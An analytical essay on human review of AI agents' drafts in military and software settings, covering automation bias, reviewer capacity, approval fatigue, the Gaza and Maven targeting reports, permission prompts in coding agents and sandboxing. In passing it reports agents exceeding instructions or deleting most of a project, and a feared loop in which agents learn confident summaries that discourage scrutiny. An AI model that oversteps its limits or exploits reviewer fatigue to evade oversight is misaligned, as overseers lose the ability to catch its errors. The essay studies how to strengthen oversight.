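Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and 37 among very experienced ones. Hawley recommends training people on tough cases that stretch their understanding of the system. The Army added scenarios like the 2003 incidents to its Patriot courses, but as of 2017 similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. These findings are reasons for the brigade to send the readiness edit to someone who knows the vehicles, and to have her practice on drafts with varied faults so that she doesn't learn to spot only last year's mistake.

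Telling reviewers how reliable the agent is helps only if the information is true. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was labelled as still being tested. The label made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and it is usually reasonable to trust a tested system more. In the experiment, though, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the label carried no information about its accuracy. A vendor who exaggerated a system's testing could have swayed the cadets more easily than the public.

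A brigade should therefore ignore general assurances about testing and show reviewers a count from its own checks, such as "6 of the last 200 readiness edits we inspected were wrong." It should restart the count when the model changes. Even an honest count may make reviewers less careful if it shows few errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point paper quotes, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Some relaxation is justified when an agent rarely errs, but reviewers still need to catch the remaining errors.

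Explanations have the weakest record of reducing automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving users a rationale doesn't consistently reduce it and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing physicians the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't reduce the effect of a biased answer either. A language model can write a fluent justification for a bad route as easily as for a good one, which is another reason to show the reviewer the engineers' own report.

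## Approval when time is short

A maintenance officer who sees the whole edit and checks it against her own sources still needs time to do so. When she doesn't have it, people tend to blame operational tempo, the pace at which a force must decide and act. But tempo only sets the deadline. How long a proper review takes depends on the draft, and how long the draft waits before anyone opens it depends largely on the number of reviewers. A proper review is possible only if

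*Q* + *R* ≤ *D*

where *Q* is the wait, *R* is the review time and *D* is the time until the deadline.

Suppose an order rerouting a fuel convoy takes ten minutes to check, and the trucks have to leave in 30. If the draft waits 25 minutes for a free reviewer, it misses the deadline even though there was enough time to check it. A second reviewer could fix that. If the trucks have to leave in five minutes, more reviewers won't help unless they can split the order between them. A requisition for 40 track assemblies can probably wait until tomorrow, so operational tempo doesn't explain approving it in ten seconds.

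### Review capacity

Suppose a brigade's agents produce 60 drafts an hour and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing every draft properly would fully occupy four people. A single reviewer can either spend one minute on each draft or review 15 properly each hour and leave 45 waiting. She will probably choose the one-minute reviews, because the people waiting for drafts will complain, whereas nobody will notice that the reviews were shortened.

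Even four reviewers can keep up only if drafts arrive at regular intervals and no review takes longer than four minutes. If the gaps between drafts and the lengths of reviews vary randomly (following exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption), the average wait is

*Q* = *C* × *R* / [*n*(1 − *u*)]

Here *n* is the number of reviewers, *u* is the share of time they are busy, and *C* is the chance that all of them are busy when a draft arrives. The table applies the formula to four reviewers who take an average of four minutes per review.

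| Drafts per hour | Share of time busy | Chance that all four are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 17% | 21 seconds |
| 48 | 80% | 60% | 3 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 79% | 8 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 89% | 18 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 96% | 58 minutes |

The wait climbs so steeply because reviewers can't use idle time in a quiet period to review drafts that arrive later. If a burst leaves ten drafts waiting, they have to clear them with spare capacity. That takes about 20 minutes when drafts arrive at 30 an hour, 100 minutes at 54, and ten hours at 59, by which time there will have been more bursts. At 60 there is no spare capacity, so the queue has no stable length.

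A fifth reviewer would cut the average wait at 60 drafts an hour to about two minutes, but each of the five would be idle 20% of the time. A manager who eliminates that idle time will bring the queue back. Real waits may also be longer than the table shows, because military work often comes in bunches, as when a new order from division requires dozens of changes at once.

### Seconds per target in Gaza

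The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Israeli targeting. Relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to The Washington Times (2024), one of the officers said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target and that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp."

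The list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the officers told Abraham that the army knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Fortune (2024), which couldn't verify the sources' accounts, reported that the check consisted mostly of confirming that the target was a man, which would not catch a man wrongly listed as a militant.

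The Israeli military disputed the report the same day. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, argue that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of the process, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then analyze the recommendations more carefully, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The dispute resumed in September 2026 when Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary based on testimony from intelligence officers and soldiers. The film portrays mass civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions, according to Balmer's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026). The Jerusalem Post responded in *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that trained air force and legal officials take part in the decisions, and that the air force sometimes diverted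 missiles in flight when civilians appeared. Much of that article also relies on unnamed sources.

Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different stages. An analyst might spend 20 seconds confirming a name, and a lawyer might then spend much longer weighing the expected civilian deaths. But if the lawyer assumes the name is correct, the longer review won't catch a man listed by mistake. The later crews at Minot similarly assumed that someone had already checked the pylon. Records of what each reviewer opened, and for how long, could help settle the question, but neither side seems to have published any.

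The Jerusalem Post also reports that the military acknowledged making more mistakes during a hostage rescue in June 2024, when a vehicle got stuck and people had minutes to decide. The operation itself set that deadline, but it's less clear that anything comparable would force 20-second checks on a long list of suspects. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or roughly 430 a day. Reviewing that many would take about 27 people on eight-hour shifts at half an hour per target, or about 270 people at five hours per target. These are rough figures, since the targets were of many kinds, but an army that wanted longer reviews could have found the staff. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews, if they happened as reported, probably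 came from a combination of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets.

Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, raises another problem that longer reviews wouldn't solve. He writes that officers could approve each strike on its own terms while the strikes together killed on an enormous scale. A much milder form of this problem arises when a reviewer approves 60 reasonable requisitions one at a time and together they empty a depot.

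### Maven in the war with Iran

In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that collects military data and helps staffs choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites reporting that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a target the AI has detected and compare ways of striking it on the same screen. Since late 2024 the system has also included Anthropic's model Claude, and commanders can have it generate and rank lists of targets, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

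Pentagon policy still required people to select every target. Adm. Charles Cooper of Central Command said AI could help planners do hours or days of work in seconds. An analysis in Defense One (2026) argues that the accidental strike on a girls' school shows that targeting had become too fast for people to validate. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing that September.

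The school strike only partly supports this. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had been part of an Iranian base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The record had been wrong for about a decade, most of it in peacetime, when analysts had plenty of time. As with the missile fuzes shipped to Taiwan, an extra hour would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to check something other than the record, such as a recent satellite image.

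The Pentagon is trying to speed up targeting further with Agent Network, the battle-management project from its January strategy. The Department of War's June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and present options to commanders "within seconds." The release says commanders remain in charge of every decision, but it doesn't specify how long they should take or how many people should check the options. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a defense intelligence security official outside the program told reporters that keeping track of every agent's performance is a major challenge.

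### The Air Force's planning trials

The best public figures on how much faster machines draft military plans come from the US Air Force's 2025 trials. In this series, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies built planning tools within weeks, and the Air Force compared plans made with and without them.

| Trial | With AI | People alone | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
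| DASH-1 | Twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | Baseline | About equal |
| DASH-2 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Officially about equal, but some AI plans weren't viable |
| DASH-3 | Plans in under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, 48% of the human plans |

The DASH-1 results come from Breaking Defense, whose article *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Maj. Gen. Robert Claude's comment that the AI's errors in DASH-2 were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer needs more time and expertise to find an error like that than to notice an order sending tanks on an air mission. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, describes accuracy as "on par with human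 performance" but also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time before a correction that would have raised the figure above 90 percent.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the striking gap in DASH-3 without much qualification. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reformatted all the briefing data so the tool could process it. That score also comes from the best of several tools, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Still, a brigade shouldn't assume that its officers, given the same few minutes, would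 write better plans than the software.

None of these figures measures how long it takes to review a plan, or how often reviewers noticed the bad ones. Claude's numbers for DASH-2 give a 400-fold difference in drafting speed. If a reviewer then spends four minutes on each of three plans, the staff has three reviewed plans after about 12 minutes with AI and 28 without it, an overall gain of a little more than twofold. Nearly all the time that remains with AI is review, so there is an obvious temptation to cut it.

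The volume of drafts is also a problem. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reviewing 6,000 solutions for four minutes each would take 400 hours. A staff doesn't need 300 solutions to one problem, though, and if it considered only three for each, it could review all of them in about four hours.

A follow-up trial in May 2026 combined several tools. Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. If one officer must approve every tasking, that officer has a fifth or a sixth as long for each.

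### From targeting to supply

The capacity arithmetic and the problem of outdated records apply equally to targets and spare parts. A supply clerk with too many requests would probably also settle on one quick test, as the Israeli officers reportedly did, perhaps checking only that every field is filled in.

Targeting decisions can have shorter deadlines than requisitions, because a target may drive away within minutes, while a unit that needs track today will still need it tomorrow. A hurried approval of a requisition also usually does less harm, since the unit can often cancel a wrong one. So even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it is little evidence of how long supply officers take or should take.

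Supply work moves more slowly, but there is more of it. Reviewing the Defense Logistics Agency's 10,000 automated orders a day would take about 83 full-time reviewers at four minutes per order. Some supply actions are also urgent, and a unit low on fuel, ammunition or blood may have less time than a targeting staff watching a fixed building.

### A software company that doubled its output

The best evidence of what happens when drafts outnumber reviewers comes from a software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active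 developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end of the study period.

The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
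| Approved by people without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Since the total number of changes also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done about the same amount of careful review as before, and either approved the extra changes with a click or didn't review them. Some silent approvals may have followed a close reading, though, because a reviewer who finds no fault has little to write.

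Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Many of the old reviews may not have been preventing such reversals, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. It's also possible that the damage doesn't show up in reversals. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

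Software companies' experience offers a brigade little reassurance, because they can usually test code automatically, undo a bad change, and hear from users when something breaks. No automatic test can check whether vehicle A-14 has track. AI reviewers won't necessarily solve the shortage of review time either. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although teams that were already struggling may have been the quickest to adopt it.

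### The Agriculture Department

Staff cuts can also cause a shortage of reviewers. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He said the department no longer had the people or the contract support, so agents would have to do the work and report back. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only on well-analyzed networks with continuous monitoring and good risk management. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He compared AI to a gun that an adult gives a child, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

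Rojas gave no figures for how many actions needed review or how long each took, so we can't tell how large his shortage of reviewers was. The department had fewer people to check drafts that were no easier to check than before, but no opponent was forcing the pace. If a gate has one reviewer for work that needs four, Rojas is right that it isn't an effective check, and openly replacing it with narrow permissions and monitoring may be safer than still requiring a signature when nobody has time to review the drafts properly.

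### The argument from enemy speed

In war, the strongest case against approval gates is that they may help the enemy win. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time needed to notice and understand an event to almost nothing, but a person still takes minutes to decide. On this view, a side that requires human approval is at a disadvantage against an opponent that lets machines decide, because the opponent can act many times before the person has acted once.

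The piece takes its evidence from cyber operations. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits two days for someone to approve a patch may therefore be too late.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. This weakens the piece's further argument that there is little point in using the AI if the reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having her if she doesn't. An agent may compare hundreds of routes before it proposes one, but the reviewer can ask the engineers in two minutes whether the bridge on that route is standing. She can't confirm as quickly that no other route was safer, so the argument is stronger for that question.

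How much a review slows a force depends on how long everything else takes. A four-minute review is far too slow if the rest of the action takes ten seconds. If the track assemblies take six days to arrive, even a four-hour wait for approval adds less than 3 percent to the total time. Even the Cipher Brief piece accepts that people add real value in much of logistics and planning, and it limits its argument to decisions in which speed is becoming the deciding factor.

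Mistakes take time too. In a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025, a team asked an AI system for a plan, and the plan ignored limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to notice, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the delay nearly lost the team the game. They describe their evidence as anecdotal, but the time that review saves can be estimated. In the invented figures for the fuel convoy, 5 percent of orders are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 percent of those, so she stops an error in 3 percent of reviews. A four-minute review saves time on average if a wrong route delays the convoy by more than about two and a quarter hours. If the order first waits 58 minutes in a queue, a wrong route would have to delay the convoy by more than 34 hours.

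The argument from speed is therefore often an objection to queues, which commanders can shorten. It applies to review itself only when the deadline is too short for a useful check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* makes a similar distinction for weapons. It proposes at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack, but exempts systems that shoot down incoming rockets, because physics sets their deadline. The five-second figure is based partly on studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car, who can't grasp the situation in under three seconds. Five seconds might be enough to take in a warning, but not to check an order containing dozens of claims. A brigade would have to find its own minimum by timing careful reviews, and even then a reviewer could let the time pass without reading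 the order.

A commander can approve limits in advance for actions that can't wait. For the rest, the brigade can add reviewers or reduce the number of drafts. In combat it may have no reviewers to add, because the few officers who know the vehicles have other jobs, but it can still limit the number of drafts. If it capped the agents at 48 drafts an hour, each draft would wait an average of about three minutes for one of four reviewers. The agents could put the convoy first and hold corrections to suppliers' street names until the night shift.

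## Approval fatigue and rare errors

If four reviewers split 48 drafts an hour evenly, each has time to check her 12. Over an eight-hour shift, she reviews 96 drafts, nearly all of them correct. The fourth premise of the argument for an approval gate is that she is still attentive when she reaches a faulty one.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows many similar approval requests. The most obvious cause is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring, as when an officer stops reading a prompt because she has seen it 60 times. Two other mechanisms can look the same in the approval record. One is the decline in vigilance when people stay on watch too long. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The other is the rare-target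 effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they seldom appear, which can affect someone who is well rested.

| Mechanism | Grows with | Does replacing the reviewer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The number of similar prompts she has seen | Yes, if the replacement has seen few |
| Declining vigilance | Time on watch | Yes |
| Rare-target effect | The scarcity of faults | Only until the replacement learns that faults are scarce |

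An officer near the end of a shift has usually seen many prompts and found few faults, so tiredness, repeated prompts and the rarity of errors may all contribute to a missed error. A brigade that misidentifies the cause can easily choose a remedy that has no effect.

### The rare-target effect

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. Training doesn't eliminate the effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it also appears in radiologists and transportation security officers.

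One explanation is that when most images contain nothing, people learn to give up sooner and inspect less of each one. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed lay in areas their eyes had never settled on. Another explanation is that the response becomes a habit, so someone who has pressed "nothing here" a hundred times may press it again before she has finished looking.

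*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that when people look for two targets in one task, they miss the rarer one more often. Giving up early or growing drowsy can't fully explain this alone, since either should make people miss both targets more often. What people expect to find seems to affect what they notice. If the agent's usual mistake is a wrong quantity, a reviewer may become good at spotting wrong quantities and still miss the rare requisition for the wrong unit.

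The effect also differs from the kind of vigilance loss Mackworth studied. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that vanish, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A drafted order also stays on the screen, so looking away for a moment won't make the officer miss a fault, but she can still stop checking too early.

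These experiments all involve searching pictures. The effect could be larger or smaller in different tasks, such as checking an order for a wrong travel time or comparing a vehicle's status with a mechanic's note. The explanation based on early quitting should still apply, since a reviewer also decides when to stop reading and which notes to open.

### When the agent improves

Suppose a brigade replaces its agent with a better one, which cuts the share of faulty drafts from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. As faults become rarer, the reviewers' catch rate falls from 70 to 30 percent. These figures are invented, and the fall is steeper than in Wolfe's experiment, where the catch rate went from 93 to 70 percent.

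| Per 1,000 drafts | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 10 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 30% |
| Faults caught, on average | 7 | 0.3 |
| Faults missed, on average | 3 | 0.7 |
| Review time at four minutes each | 67 hours | 67 hours |
| Review time per fault caught | 9.5 hours | 222 hours |

The brigade is safer, because fewer than one faulty draft per 1,000 gets through instead of three. But its reviewers catch about 23 times fewer faulty drafts for the same work. A factor of ten comes from the agent making fewer errors, and would appear even if the reviewers were as alert as ever. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from their lost attention.

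Under the cost rule, a gate that costs $65 per draft, like the one on the track requisition, is worth its cost with the old agent if each fault it catches saves more than about $9,300. With the new agent, each catch has to save more than about $217,000. Catching a fault in a requisition for spare track is unlikely to save that much, but catching an edit that would lead a commander to rely on broken vehicles might.

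A commander who sees fewer errors may credit human approval. In this example, the decline is due entirely to the agent, and approval has become nearly useless except against very large losses.

### Overridden alerts in medicine

Hospitals have decades of experience with frequent warnings. Prescribing software alerts clinicians to drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and clinicians dismiss many of the alerts and carry on. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. A 2020 review by Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues found nearly the same range, 46 to 96 percent.

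These override rates have the same weakness as approval rates, because a high one may mean only that most alerts are useless. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. They reasoned that overloaded clinicians would accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts, while clinicians who were becoming desensitized would accept a newly introduced alert less often as the months passed.

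The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as repeated reminders for the same patient made up a larger share of the total. Workload made no detectable difference, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over time, which is evidence against habituation as the main reason clinicians ignored alerts, at least over months. They seem to have ignored alerts mostly when they received several at once or already knew the information.

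An officer reviewing a routine approval request has a harder job than a clinician responding to an alert, because the alert indicates that something may be wrong and usually what it is, while the request gives the officer no reason to suspect a fault. The practical lesson from clinical alerts may still apply, in which case the software should merge the requests if the agent asks about vehicle A-14 three times in one day.

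### Permission prompts in coding agents

Programmers have approved more agent actions than anyone else, and software companies can count their decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the company's coding agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

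The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like approval fatigue, but we can't tell from the experiment what caused it. Testers who had seen 50 prompts had also worked longer, and none of those prompts had contained a planted danger. Some may have reached 50 because they had clicked quickly from the start. The 17 percent is more troubling, because fatigue can hardly explain why five out of six people approved a dangerous command near the beginning. They may not have understood the command, may not have cared what happened in a test environment, or may have been used to approving prompts at work.

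Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same commands. People stopped only six that the check allowed, so adding human review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The company has an interest in this result, and its testers weren't risking projects of their own. Even so, a brigade can't assume its officers would do much better until it has tested them.

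Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work, so they can evidently say no. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan when she prefers another approach. Still, the contrast fits the rare-target effect, since people expect to find something to object to when four plans in ten are unwanted.

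Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee recalled worrying about permissions until the requests began to look alike: "after that, I stopped caring." Another, with three hours left before a delivery, read nothing, so the third premise failed as much as the fourth.

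People are poor judges of their own attention, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than a third. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities. The study still suggests where people direct their attention when it is scarce, as 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they didn't expect. A faulty readiness edit might not get this closer look, since it looks like every other readiness edit.

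Many users turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses, including the 31 with uninformative prompts. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, so at least six reports involved both problems. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The 80 cases show that people will turn off approval prompts that annoy them enough, but they aren't examples of tired reviewers, because the users were no longer reviewing the agent's actions. Because the study collected reports of problems, it can't be used to estimate how often auto-approval leads to them.

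An officer usually can't turn off the brigade's approval requirement, but she can get a similar result by asking for a wider standing authority than the evidence supports, or by staying logged in so a colleague can click through the queue.

### Slower losses

Sleep restores vigilance, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also does damage that rest won't repair. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is when it fails. A maintenance officer who approves readiness edits for a year without visiting the motor pool may no longer know what a worn track looks like. Even when wide awake, she might then be unable to judge the draft, which would be a failure of the second premise rather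 than of attention.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other tasks. For example, it cites initial findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. Unused skills plausibly fade, but the paper does not measure how quickly reviewers of agents' actions lose theirs.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on AI safety research, recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. That is sensible if someone measures reliability by checking vehicles, but a brigade that relies on approval rates can create a similar loop without training anything, because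 it will treat careless approvals as reasons to let the agent do more.

People can approve fewer actions individually and still supervise an agent. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of answering each request. This works only if someone can see the agent's work in time to stop it.

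### A model in which more review lowers safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a model in which asking a person for approval more often can make a system more dangerous. The model uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, weighted toward hard cases. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or an outright block. A language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead and the rest go to a reviewer, so a lower threshold means more requests.

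The reviewer stops a dangerous action with a probability that depends on how many requests she has already handled:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the reviewer's load, the number of reviews so far, and *C* is her capacity. Her accuracy is 100 percent up to *C*, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20 percent at the 65th review.

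Dangerous actions can therefore get through if the threshold is high, because the software doesn't request approval for them, or if it is low, because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
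| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan modeled reviewers rather than studying real ones. The finding that safety peaks and then falls follows largely from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed. In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 125 does best when she sees every action. The model also includes no breaks.

Reviewing more drafts can let more faults through. Suppose a brigade's agent produces 100 drafts, ten of them faulty, and software ranks them by risk. The riskiest 40 contain eight of the faults. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees only those 40 catches about 7.5 faults and misses 2.5, including the two in drafts she never sees. If she sees all 100 in random order, she catches about 5.6 and misses 4.4.

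But if she sees all 100 with the riskiest first, she catches about 8.1. The extra 60 reviews add only 0.6 of a fault to her total, but they come after the important ones and so can't make her miss faults there. In this model, sending a reviewer more drafts is dangerous only when she sees harmless ones before risky ones. The brigade can easily sort requisitions that can wait until the afternoon, but it can't easily sort orders for a convoy about to leave, so there it has to hold back requests to keep the reviewer fresh.

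The model also assumes that the reviewer catches every fault at first, but Anthropic's testers did not. If the officer caught 17 percent of faults in her first 50 reviews and 5 percent afterwards, she would catch about 1.4 of the ten faults by reviewing the riskiest 40 requests, and 1.1 by reviewing all 100 in random order. Sending her fewer requests would still be better, but the brigade's main problem would be that she misses most faults even when she is fresh.

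### Fewer gates

Letting agents take harmless actions without approval addresses both habituation and the rarity of errors among the requests people review. Coding agents do this with a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent works freely inside those limits, and the user is notified when it tries to go outside them. In the company's tests, this cut permission prompts by 84 percent, a figure the company repeats in *How we contain Claude across products*.

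If a brigade could remove 840 of 1,000 requests without removing any faulty ones, the ten faults would be among the remaining 160 drafts, and the fault rate would rise from 1 to 6.25 percent. With the same total review time, reviewers would have about six times as long for each draft. In practice, some faults would be among the 840 removed. If two were, reviewers would have to catch seven of the remaining eight to match the seven they caught before. The 84 percent also measures the reduction in prompts rather than in harm, and an agent can still do plenty of damage to the files inside its sandbox.

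Another way to ask less often is to review changes in batches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary state until the user accepts or discards them. On 112 routine tasks, this required fewer interactions and matched the usual success rate of 99 percent. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were held for the user to review. The researchers didn't measure how often a person would notice the fault in such a batch. A brigade could hold a day's readiness edits in the same way if nobody needs the figures before the evening.

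Software can also screen the requests first, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions where an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic warned that the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Rotation, variety and second readers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. These should help officers stay vigilant and give habituation time to fade. They can't do much about the rarity of errors, since the officer who takes over at noon still gets only one faulty draft in 1,000. Rotation can also assign the readiness edits to someone who doesn't know the vehicles. It would be better for the maintenance officer to alternate between approving edits and inspecting vehicles herself, which would give her a rest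 from the screen and maintain the skill she needs to judge the edits.

Changing the look of a prompt may delay habituation, because people tune out what stays the same. But if the colors change at random, the officer will soon learn that they mean nothing. Variation is more useful when it carries information, for example if irreversible actions have a different layout and require the officer to type the number of vehicles. The special layout has to stay uncommon, or officers will tune it out too.

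Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies for the rare-target effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer improved detection. These bursts also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that known targets with feedback help because they make targets seem more common, and that they help only if they resemble the real ones. For a brigade, this would mean planting known faults among the drafts, which would also measure the share of faults that reviewers catch.

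Second readers did better in other experiments. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes one in which two people searching simulated mammograms missed significantly fewer targets than one person did. In another, people missed fewer targets when each searched for a different kind. A brigade could ask one officer to check quantities and another to check vehicle status, which takes less work than having both read everything. The crews at Minot also had several checks, but people relied on the earlier ones, so the second officer should not see the first one's answer.

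The same paper mentions a simpler remedy. In one study, people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, presumably because some misses were slips that they noticed a moment too late. The maintenance system could hold each approved edit for 30 seconds and show a button to withdraw the approval. The officer could then correct her slips, but she would still miss faults she never saw.

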